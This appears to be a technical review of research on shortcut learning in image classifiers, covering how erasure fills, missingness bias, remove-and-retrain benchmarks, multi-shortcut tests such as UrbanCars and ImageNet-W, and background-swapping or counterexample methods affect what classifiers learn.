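Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how much evidence different fills leave. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures of birds, outlined each bird with a segmentation network, and replaced it with a blurred copy, grey, noise or an inpainted patch. An inpainter is a network that generates plausible content for a hole from what surrounds it. They then classified the results with Inception-v3, which had not trained on such pictures. The similarity score compares each picture with the original and equals 1 if the two are identical:

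| Version of the bird | Correct class | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3% | 1.000 |
| Blurred | 26.4% | 0.941 |
| Grey | 13.3% | 0.731 |
| Inpainted | 8.9% | 0.707 |
| Noise | 4.4% | 0.692 |

Subtraction can't reliably show how much each cue contributes to the 26.4%. The inpainted pictures keep the background but not the outline, which would put the background's share at 8.9 points. Grey adds the outline, for another 4.4, and blur adds the bird's colours and coarse shading, for the last 13.1. But the noise-filled pictures have the same outline and background as the grey ones, and Inception-v3 recognised only 4.4% of them. The fill must therefore affect the answers in other ways, for example by making the picture look like something else, so the background's true share could be higher than 8.9 points. It could also be lower, because the segmentation may have left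 a foot or a beak visible.

To separate these sources, one could paste the blurred bird onto a neutral background to see what it contributes alone. To see what the background contributes, one could cover the bird in its original picture with a rectangle large enough to hide its outline.

Agarwal and Nguyen also blurred whole pictures with σ = 10. Across 2,000 pictures that the classifier had originally got right, it still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. A classifier trained on blurred pictures could learn to get even more information from them.

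Inpainting removed more evidence than blur or grey, but it suits guided erasure only in some cases. When the mask covers part of an object, the inpainter may paint that part back. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a grey patch over part of a freight car lowered the classifier's probability from 0.83 to 0.39, while the inpainter completed the car. An inpainter could likewise give a cow a new muzzle after the original was masked. Filling in the background around a visible bird also worked badly, because the inpainter added feathers and beaks to it. Inpainting works best when the mask covers the whole object, but guided erasure then leaves the classifier the least core evidence to learn from.

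The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says there is no agreement on the best way to erase information from a picture. It calls inpainting and blurring good candidates and warns that filling an area with a fixed colour doesn't necessarily remove information.

### Missingness bias

A fill can push the classifier towards a particular wrong answer. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) describes this effect as missingness bias. The researchers blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet pictures and recorded how a ResNet-50's predictions changed. Many predictions moved to classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble the pattern of black squares more than the visible parts of the picture. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the changed predictions had little to do with the picture's content. The predictions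 changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first, so the loss of important evidence can't explain the effect.

Jain and colleagues found a similar bias whether they filled the patches with the average colour, one random colour per picture or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. However, their blur used a window 21 pixels wide with σ = 10. This cuts off most of the Gaussian's tails, so the blur averages only about as widely as a full Gaussian with σ between 5 and 6. Part of the reduction may therefore come from content that survived the blur, as they also point out. They could still roughly tell what completely blurred pictures showed.

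A vision transformer can avoid the fill. Because it processes patches as a set, a program can leave out the vectors for hidden patches and run the network on the rest. In the same tests, a small vision transformer usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class. Blacking out pixels also affected the transformer less than the ResNet, though leaving out patches worked better.

Training with the fill reduces the bias. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random, its predictions became much more stable under the same black patches. In missing-cue tests of guided erasure, a classifier trained with black masks may therefore score higher just because it has learned to ignore black patches, which is also the problem with Zhong and colleagues' test with covered pictures. A fair comparison needs a fill that either both classifiers or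 neither has trained on. Very large patches caused less bias than small ones, so the problem may be milder for a single guided mask than for a grid of squares.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, address the unfamiliar fill by retraining the network on it. Their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), evaluates attribution maps in four steps:

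1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger drop means that the map found more of the information that a network can use.

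Replacing 90% of pixels, chosen at random as a control, cut an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a ResNet-50 trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the collapse therefore came from the unfamiliar fill. A scattered tenth of the pixels still shows most of the picture, so the result doesn't mean that those pixels contain many independent cues.

Hooker and colleagues found that three common attribution methods, including plain gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random on any of the three image collections. Two methods that combine maps from several noisy copies of a picture did much better. They didn't test Grad-CAM, which many guided-erasure methods use, so the results don't show how well those masks work.

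ROAR can also show that the data contain a second sufficient cue, if a retrained network is still accurate after the strongest cue has been removed from every picture. This result doesn't show that the original network used the second cue. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until the last of several redundant features is gone. Testing what the original network can use requires hiding the strongest cue without retraining, which brings back the problem of the unfamiliar fill.

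Retraining creates its own problem, because a network can learn to identify the class from the shape of the mask. If the map follows the outline of a heron, for example, the grey area is heron-shaped. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this problem class information leakage. When the hidden pixels were filled with the average colour, the masks alone carried almost as much information about the class as the filled pictures did. The paper proposes noisy linear imputation, which interpolates the hidden pixels from their surroundings and adds noise, making the mask's outline harder to recover.

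*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) repeats the warning that retrained networks can predict the label from the mask, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still includes a test with the interpolated fill to limit this leakage. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that processing a map without reference to the network or the data can improve its ROAR score, and that the benchmark favours blurry masks. They saw the same pattern with the interpolated fill.

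Like ROAR's retraining step, guided erasure computes a mask from the picture, covers the masked area with a visible fill and keeps the original label. The classifier can therefore lower its training loss by learning what masks for each class look like, but this cue is absent from intact test pictures. Coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's reveal less of the object's outline than pixel-level maps, but their position and size may still differ between classes. Training a small classifier on the masks alone would test for this. If it predicts the labels well, one could also apply each mask to pictures of other classes, so that the mask's shape no longer identifies the label.

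### Softening the edge

Even a mask whose shape reveals nothing about the class leaves an edge. Lee, Zaheer and colleagues, in *SmoothMix*, argue that the sudden change at the border disturbs the network's filters and gives it something to latch on to. Their method blends two pictures A and B, as CutMix does, but with a gradual mask:

G(u, v) = exp(−[(u − μ_u)² + (v − μ_v)²] / 2σ²)

x̃ = G · A + (1 − G) · B

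The centre (μ_u, μ_v) is chosen at random, without an attribution map. Picture A dominates at the centre and fades outwards, to a weight of 61% at a distance of σ. The average of G over the picture determines the weight of A's label.

The evidence on ordinary pictures is weak. On ImageNet, the error was 22.34% with SmoothMix and 21.40% with CutMix. On CIFAR-100, the average error over five runs was 14.82% with SmoothMix and 14.95% with CutMix, a difference well within the variation between runs. Lee, Zaheer and colleagues also tested a square mask with softened borders, which is closer to CutMix and so isolates the effect of the edge better. Its error on CIFAR-100 was 14.74%, against 14.47% for both CutMix and the round mask.

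On ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, SmoothMix had an average error of 56.64%, compared with 59.61% for CutMix. The largest gain was on fog, where the error fell from 50.97% to 38.39%, but SmoothMix did slightly worse on blurred pictures. Fog has no hard edges, so the benefit may come from training on semi-transparent mixtures rather than from removing a border. A soft mask would still be sensible for guided blurring, because blurring a patch with a hard mask also leaves a visible edge.

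### Patches from other pictures

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, ran one experiment to compare which regions to mask and how to fill them. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and masked either random patches or the object or context identified by a class activation map. They left out the masked patches, filled them all from one other picture, or filled each from a different picture.

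They didn't train on the masked pictures with the original labels, because a mask can remove what the label refers to. Instead, the fine-tuned network f had to produce the same features as the original pretrained network f₀ on each masked picture x′, while also learning the labels of intact pictures:

loss = classification loss on (x, y) + 30 · ‖f₀(x′) − f(x′)‖²

(The second term is an average over the features.) Suppose every red admiral butterfly in the training set sits on a flower, and we mask the butterfly. Keeping the original label would train the network to classify the flower alone as a red admiral. This loss instead trains it to match the pretrained network's representation of a flower without a butterfly, which discourages it from using the flower as a shortcut.

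The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, followed by average accuracy on five harder collections with new photographs, drawings, sketches, unusual viewpoints and difficult natural pictures (in %):

| Masked region | Patches left out | Filled from one picture | Filled from several pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5 / 51.2 | 77.6 / 52.7 | 78.0 / 51.9 |
| Context | 77.8 / 51.1 | 77.2 / 52.6 | 78.2 / 51.1 |
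| Object | 77.7 / 51.9 | 77.5 / 53.1 | 77.9 / 52.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reached 75.9%, and 44.2% on the harder collections. Training the model to match the pretrained network's features on intact pictures raised these figures to 76.9% and 51.3%, so most of the gain on the harder collections came without any masking. The best masked version added 1.8 points. The fill mattered more than guidance here. Filling the masked patches from one picture instead of leaving them out added 1.2 to 1.5 points, whereas masking the object instead of random patches added only 0.4 with the same fill.

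Leaving patches out did worse, which is surprising because it adds no colour or edge. Xiao, Tang and colleagues explain that the masks are imperfect and the pretrained network may still recognise the object from its visible parts. With a medium cut-off, for example, the masks covered only 33% of the object. Patches from another picture interfere with what remains. That helps a method meant to make the object unrecognisable, but it could hurt guided erasure with the original label, which needs the remaining parts to stay recognisable.

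### Guiding attention in robots

A recent robotics method also tries to stop a network from using context, but it leaves the pictures unmasked. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, work with pretrained networks that turn camera pictures into robot movements. They trained a separate network on human annotations to mark the robot, the objects it needs and other relevant regions. While fine-tuning the robot's network, they add a loss that penalises the difference between its attention and this mask:

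‖ā / Σā − w / Σw‖²

Here ā lists the network's average attention to each patch and w lists the mask's values. The robot doesn't need the mask after training.

Sun and colleagues tested the network π₀.₅ on eight simulated tasks. When they put unrelated objects on the table, its average success rate was 41% with ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with the attention loss. On five tasks with a real robot, distractors such as spare furniture parts reduced the success rate from 60% to 27% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from 69% to 53% with the attention loss.

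This is strong evidence that the guided network performs better around irrelevant objects, although each real-world figure for a single task comes from only 30 attempts. It gives no evidence of a second cue, because the method concentrates attention on regions people have marked, and the tests add distractors rather than hide part of the mug or the drawer.

### A direct test of guided blurring

These experiments don't establish what a classifier learns from guided blurring. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred only test pictures, as did Jain and colleagues. Chen and colleagues' SS-CA comes closer because its training fill includes a blurred copy, but they didn't try the fill on random regions or compare different strengths of blur.

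A direct test would vary the region and the fill separately. The region could be the one the attribution map marks, a random one of the same shape and size, or none. The fill could be a weak blur, a strong blur, the average colour or an inpainted patch. Each version would keep the same share of intact pictures and train for the same time, and several runs of each would measure the variation between runs. Another control would blur whole pictures, because blur may shift a network from relying on texture to relying on shape wherever it is applied.

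The test pictures would need a replaceable background and several annotated parts, such as a bird's head, wings and tail. Hiding each part in turn, with a fill that none of the classifiers had seen in training, would show whether guided blurring added a cue. Presenting the blurred part alone would show whether the classifier had instead learned to use the blur itself as a cue.

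## Several shortcuts at once: UrbanCars and ImageNet-W

Most tests of guided erasure contain one known shortcut, such as the background in Waterbirds. An ordinary photograph can contain several, and if one is hidden, the classifier can still use the others. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced two tests to measure this, UrbanCars and ImageNet-W.

### A car, a background and a second object

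UrbanCars consists of composite pictures, and the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each car stands in front of a street or a country scene, with a second object to its right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set of 8,000 pictures, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and the second object independently matches it at the same rate. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, and both conflict with the car in 0.25%, or 20 pictures. In the test set, all combinations are equally common.

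Worst-group accuracy would mainly reflect the pictures where both shortcuts conflict with the car. Li and colleagues therefore report three gaps. Each is the accuracy on one kind of conflicting picture minus the accuracy at the training frequencies (accuracy in %, gaps in points):

| Training | Accuracy at training frequencies | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
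| Plain | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Cutout | 97.8 | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |

The plain classifier uses all three cues. It was right on 82.3% of pictures when only the background conflicted with the car and on 86.4% when only the object did, because the car and the other shortcut usually outweighed the misleading cue. When both shortcuts conflicted with the car, accuracy was 28.4%. The classifier was usually right with one misleading cue and usually wrong with two, as in the two-cue example once a third cue was added.

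Cutout, which hides random rectangles, hardly changed the gaps, but Li and colleagues tested it only mildly, with a masking probability of 0.1. CutMix, which pastes in patches from other images and mixes the labels by area, tripled the background gap and more than halved the object gap. Li and colleagues attribute this to the mixed labels, which train the network to weigh each class by the area it occupies. The layout of UrbanCars fits this explanation: the box around the car covers a quarter of the image and the box around the second object a sixteenth, and most of the rest is background. On Waterbirds, CutMix lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.9% to 47.4%, while Cutout left it almost unchanged at 74.9%.

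### A watermark on every test picture

ImageNet-W tests a shortcut that Li and colleagues found in ImageNet itself. Many training pictures of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. A ResNet-50 recognises only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of pictures across all classes. ImageNet-W adds a semi-transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times, to every validation picture. The main measures are the drop in accuracy over all 1,000 classes and the rise for cartons, where the watermark now helps:

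| Training of a ResNet-50 | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Drop with the watermark (points) | Rise for "carton" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.1 | 26.7 | 40 |
| Cutout | 77.0 | 18.0 | 32 |
| CutMix | 78.5 | 14.8 | 22 |

Both methods appear to reduce the use of the watermark, though neither was designed for it. However, their ranking is unreliable. An appendix table in the same paper lists nearly the same ordinary accuracies and the same rises for "carton", but drops of 16.3 points for Cutout and 19.5 for CutMix. When Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer on frozen features, the drop was 25.4 points with plain training, 25.1 with Cutout and 25.8 with CutMix. Any benefit must therefore come from the features a network learns rather than from how its last layer weights them.

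The carton shortcut also doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy. The watermark raised the plain network's average probability for "carton" by only 7.6 percentage points, so most of the 26.7 lost points can't be pictures that the network now calls cartons. Some of the loss may come from unfamiliar writing across the object. The probability of "carton" rose by 2.9 points with Cutout and 1.9 with CutMix, which is clearer evidence than the accuracy figures that both methods weakened this shortcut. The loss also depends on the writing used. The plain network lost 6.1 points with the Chinese characters for the numbers one to six and 2.7 with a Japanese word.

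Both methods slightly increased the use of backgrounds. Replacing a background from the right class with a random one lowered accuracy by 5.5 points with plain training, 5.9 with Cutout and 6.3 with CutMix. Such small differences need care, because a gap also grows when only ordinary accuracy improves. For example, Cutout raised ordinary accuracy but left accuracy on pictures with altered textures at 7.1%. The gap between the two therefore grew from 69.0 to 70.0 points, which is why Li and colleagues list Cutout as increasing the use of texture. CutMix did lower accuracy on the altered pictures, to 5.7%.

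### Reducing one shortcut and widening the gap for another

Methods designed to remove shortcuts show the effect more strongly. Two examples are Group DRO, which needs labels for the shortcut, and Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to a first classifier's mistakes instead. Their gaps on UrbanCars were:

| Method | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
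| Group DRO, background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Just Train Twice, first classifier trained for one epoch | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first classifier trained for two epochs | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |

When Group DRO had labels for only one shortcut, the gap for the other more than doubled. Just Train Twice switched from one shortcut to the other after one extra epoch. Li and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the classifier learns the cues in plain training. After one epoch, the classifier's answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and with the second object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were roughly 71%. An attribution map would probably also depend on timing, so a mask from an early checkpoint could target a different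 shortcut from one computed after training.

Editing one known shortcut also left others in place. On ImageNet, replacing the background keeps a watermark that lies across the object, and repainting a picture in another style can make the watermark's characters stand out more. With either method, the rise for "carton" grew from 30 to 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so this difference amounts to three pictures. The evidence from UrbanCars is much stronger.

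### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, requires someone to name the shortcuts in advance:

1. For each named shortcut, make copies of the training pictures in which only that shortcut changes. For UrbanCars, this means swapping in the background or the second object from a picture of the other class.
2. Train one shared network to extract features, with a separate last layer for each kind of copy and one for the original pictures.
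3. Train a further layer to recognise which kind of copy a picture is.
4. At test time, use that layer's output to weight the predictions of the separate last layers.

Li and colleagues use separate layers because the alterations can interfere with each other. For example, repainting a picture can emphasise its watermark. On UrbanCars, the gaps shrank to −2.1 for the background, −2.7 for the object and −5.9 for both. On ImageNet, with only the last layers trained, the drop in accuracy from the watermark shrank from 25.4 to 6.2 points, and the drop from a random background shrank from 5.2 to 3.8. Ordinary accuracy fell by just 0.14 points.

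Much of this comes from the edited pictures. A single last layer trained on all the copies reduced the watermark drop to 6.7 points. The separate layers helped more with backgrounds, where the single layer still lost 5.1 points. Averaging the separate layers with equal weights was much worse for watermarks, with a drop of 17.8 points, so the layer that recognises the kind of copy is necessary. With a frozen feature extractor on UrbanCars, the gap for pictures with both conflicts was still −43.3, so the features had to change too.

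The method's main limitation is that it doesn't address unnamed shortcuts, and Li and colleagues warn that it may make models rely on them more. Their UrbanCars edits also relied on exact masks of the car and the second object.

### Why the other gap widens

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, a single-author preprint, offers a theory of this effect for linear classifiers. Each picture contains one core cue and several shortcuts, which agree with the label or oppose it independently of each other. In the version for noisy data, a cue that agrees with the label with probability p has the strength

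s = log(p / (1 − p))

A cue that is right 82% of the time has a strength of about 1.5, and one that is right 88% of the time has a strength of about 2. For noiseless data and very long training, the strength is the square of the cue's size. This matches the earlier two-cue classifier, where cues of sizes 3 and 1 contributed in the ratio nine to one.

Editing neutralises a shortcut if it replaces the shortcut at random in every training picture, so that it no longer predicts the label. The classifier then gives it no weight. For a group of test pictures with an intact core cue, the classifier is right exactly when this margin is positive:

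margin = core + agreeing shortcuts − opposing shortcuts

The sums include only shortcuts that the edits have not neutralised. Take a core cue of strength 1.5 and two shortcuts, A and B, of strength 2 each:

| Test pictures | No edits | A neutralised | A and B neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree with the label | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Only A opposes | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Only B opposes | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
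| Both oppose | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Neutralising A makes the classifier misclassify the group where only B opposes the core cue, which it had classified correctly because A and the core cue together outweighed B. The worst margin still improves, from −2.5 to −0.5, but accuracy in the worst group stays at zero until B is neutralised too. In general, the classifier gets every group right once the core cue is stronger than the remaining shortcuts combined, so neutralising the strongest shortcuts first takes the fewest steps.

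B has a strength of 2 before and after the edit, so a wider gap doesn't show that the classifier gives the other shortcut more weight, although people often describe it that way. The pictures with both conflicts help to distinguish the two explanations. Group DRO with only background labels widened the object gap but narrowed the gap for both conflicts from 68.5 to 56.5 points, as the theory predicts when a classifier loses a cue that had helped it. CutMix widened the gap for both conflicts from 69.2 to 86.5 points. Under the theory, a method that only neutralises shortcuts can't do this, so CutMix probably did make the classifier rely more on the background.

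The theory assumes that training edits every picture. In Alavi's simulations, when training edited only half the pictures, the shortcuts kept some weight and just 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

### Edits that damage the core cue

An edit meant to change the background may also change the animal. Alavi analyses the worst case, where the edit reverses the core cue and the picture keeps its label, such as a cow turned into a camel but still labelled "cow". If a share δ of the edited pictures has this fault, all groups remain correct as long as

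δ < (p − q) / (2p − 1)

Here p is the probability that the core cue agrees with the label, and q expresses the combined strength of the remaining shortcuts as a probability. With p = 0.95 and one remaining shortcut that is right 88% of the time, the limit is 7.8%. With no shortcut left, q is 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%. Neutralising more shortcuts thus makes training more tolerant of faulty edits.

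Faulty pictures do far more harm when the data are noiseless. In one simulation, a single faulty picture among 1,000 drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, when the classifier fitted that picture. Suppose every training picture with a meadow is labelled "cow" and the edits haven't neutralised the meadow cue. The faulty picture shows a camel on a meadow, labelled "cow". In the simulation, a genuine camel on a meadow is the same picture with the opposite label, so any classifier that fits the first gets the second wrong. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance of faulty pictures, because the classifier no longer had to fit every picture. Including one genuine training picture in which the meadow conflicts with the label also gives the core cue some weight again.

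Erasing a core cue does less harm than reversing it. An empty meadow labelled "cow" doesn't contradict any genuine picture, and a classifier can fit it and still recognise a camel on a meadow if it gives the animal more weight than the grass. For noisy data, the formula for strength quantifies the difference. Reversing the core cue in 10% of pictures lowers its agreement with the label from 95% to 86%, and its strength from 2.9 to 1.8. Erasing it in a random 10% leaves its strength at 2.9, because the cue agrees with the label just as often in the pictures that still show it.

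Long training on noiseless data weakens this protection. Take the two-cue classifier with the animal as the strong cue and the background as the weak one, and train it with very small steps on the exponential loss, as before. The background eventually outweighs the animal in each of these cases, but at very different times (step size times number of steps):

| Training pictures altered, with labels kept | Time until the background outweighs the animal |
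|---|---|
| Animal reversed in 1 of 1,000 | about 480 |
| Animal erased in 1 of 1,000 | about 90 million |
| Animal erased in half | about 50 |

In this model, erasing the animal from a few pictures thus does almost no harm, but erasing it from a large share of them is as harmful as a faulty edit. Guided erasure usually masks a large share of the pictures, which is another reason for MaskTune to stop after one epoch.

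### Checks on deep networks and photographs

Alavi tested the predictions on a ResNet-18 trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Each picture also had a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating, all of which matched the label 95% of the time. Plain training reached 99.2% accuracy on ordinary test pictures and 0% in the worst group. Neutralising all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

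Alavi neutralised the shortcuts in every possible combination and recorded how neutralising each additional one changed each group's accuracy. About 72% of the changes were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those were in the predicted direction. When training neutralised a shortcut that had agreed with the label while another still opposed the label, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. Accuracy was predicted to stay the same in groups whose opposing shortcuts were all neutralised already, but it fell by 8.5 points. In some of these pictures, the network misread the animal, and a shortcut that agreed with the label had corrected the error until it was neutralised. Faulty edits lowered accuracy gradually rather than at the sharp threshold the linear theory predicts.

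In a version with eight shortcuts, changing one at a time rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven still favored the original answer. In three of five runs, counting changed answers revealed none of the shortcuts, while measuring the change in the network's score revealed all eight. So if hiding one region leaves the answer unchanged, an experimenter can't conclude that the classifier didn't use that region.

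The second check used a version of Waterbirds with a semi-transparent watermark as another shortcut. For a pretrained ResNet-50, the accuracies in % were:

| Neutralised in training | Only background opposes | Only watermark opposes | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | – | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | – | 85.8 |
| Both | – | – | 98.2 |

Neutralising one shortcut again lowered accuracy, by 3.8 and 5.7 points, on pictures where only the other shortcut conflicted with the label. The losses were much smaller than on the cats and dogs, probably because the pretrained network recognises birds well. With only the background neutralised, replacing the bird with one of the other type in 5% of training pictures cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The limits Alavi set in advance for such faults were too generous. A correction for the unequal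 numbers of waterbirds and landbirds fits the results better, but Alavi derived it after seeing them.

The linear results are easy to check by hand, and the results on photographs support their direction. The experiments still need to be rerun independently, particularly because Alavi discloses using AI tools to develop the theory, draft the proofs, run the experiments and interpret the results.

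### What this means for guided erasure

Neither Li and colleagues nor Alavi tested guided erasure, but the theory applies to it. Suppose the core cue has strength 2.5 and the two shortcuts have strengths 2 and 1, so the worst margin is 2.5 − 2 − 1 = −0.5. Neutralising the stronger shortcut would raise the worst margin to 1.5, and the classifier would be correct on every group. But an attribution map that marks the strongest cue would mark the core cue here. If erasure removes that cue's weight completely, the worst margin falls to −3. As in the two-cue example with the labels exchanged, nothing in the procedure distinguishes the core cue from a shortcut.

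Hiding regions at random avoids always targeting the core cue, but it doesn't identify the shortcuts either. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on pictures with misleading backgrounds, watermarks or both. The networks relied more on the backgrounds than on the watermarks, and Zhao and colleagues warn that removing a weak shortcut may leave the strong one in place. Their method masks random positions in the network's attention weights and trains the remaining attention to match that of a second network, itself trained to be less overconfident. They report better accuracy on altered test pictures without a loss on ordinary ones. But if the second network attends to the background, the first learns to do the same.

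Alavi's own procedure, PEEL, tries a list of edits, keeps those that change the classifier's score most, and then audits 50 examples of each for damage to the object. Guided erasure has a score test but no audit. On the bird photographs, PEEL's score test selected changes to the background and the watermark, but also the replacement of the bird. The audit rejected the bird replacement, and worst-group accuracy reached 98.2%, compared with 85.6% without the audit.

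On UrbanCars, PEEL raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%. Swapping the background then changed only 1.0% of the classifier's answers, down from 22.9%, so it had largely stopped using the background. PEEL thus replaced one cue with a more desirable one rather than adding a second. The result also depends on exact edits, which are possible because the pictures are composites. When a generative model made the edits instead, worst-group accuracy was 72.0%, and on CelebA this variant did slightly worse than plain training.

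### Naming the object or checking the label

Background swapping avoids the problem by having people mark the object. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, label small patches of a few hundred pictures as foreground or background and train a detector on them. For Waterbirds, 287 pictures were enough. The detector separates the object from the background in every training picture, an inpainter fills the holes the objects leave, and the program pastes each object onto a randomly chosen background.

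Their hardest test removes every training picture in which the bird and the background conflict. Plain training reached 33.4% accuracy in the worst group, and adding CutMix, a related mixing method and colour changes lowered this to 15.9%. Background swapping reached about 92%, 13.1 points above the next best method, which used exact outlines of the birds. MaskTune and similar methods can't be relied on to match this, because training data without exceptions doesn't show whether the bird or the background defines the label, information that the few hundred marked pictures supply.

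The choice of fill mattered little here, as Roder and Schweighofer found that scrambled pixels, or no inpainting at all, could also give strong results. The method only removes shortcuts that lie outside the marked object. If people had marked only the truck in an UrbanCars image as foreground, the method would replace the cow beside it, but a watermark across the truck would move with the truck to every new background.

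Generated counterexamples can also address shortcuts on the object. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use a generative model to alter a picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, either a person or another model, then checks whether the feature that defines the label has changed. If it has, the new picture gets the new label, and otherwise it keeps the old one. For example, a portrait of a blond woman may turn into one of a blond man, which the classifier labels "not blond". The teacher confirms that the hair is still blond, so the picture keeps its "blond" label and is added to the training set, where it helps fill the group of blond men that CelebA lacks.

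Checking the label prevents the fault that Alavi analyses, as long as the teacher is right. A picture in which a cow has become a camel gets the label "camel" and is used for training. Bender and colleagues point out that attribution maps can miss shortcuts such as an object's position, its scale or the overall colour, and can't mark a feature that is absent. A generated picture can change any of these, whereas a mask can only hide a region. They report better results than competing methods on five datasets, including one with a copyright tag and one with tissue slides from different hospitals. The method needs a judgement for each generated picture. Thousands of human judgements would be impractical in large experiments, so they also use artificial teachers with privileged information, such as a model trained on data without the shortcut, which is rarely available when the shortcut is unknown.
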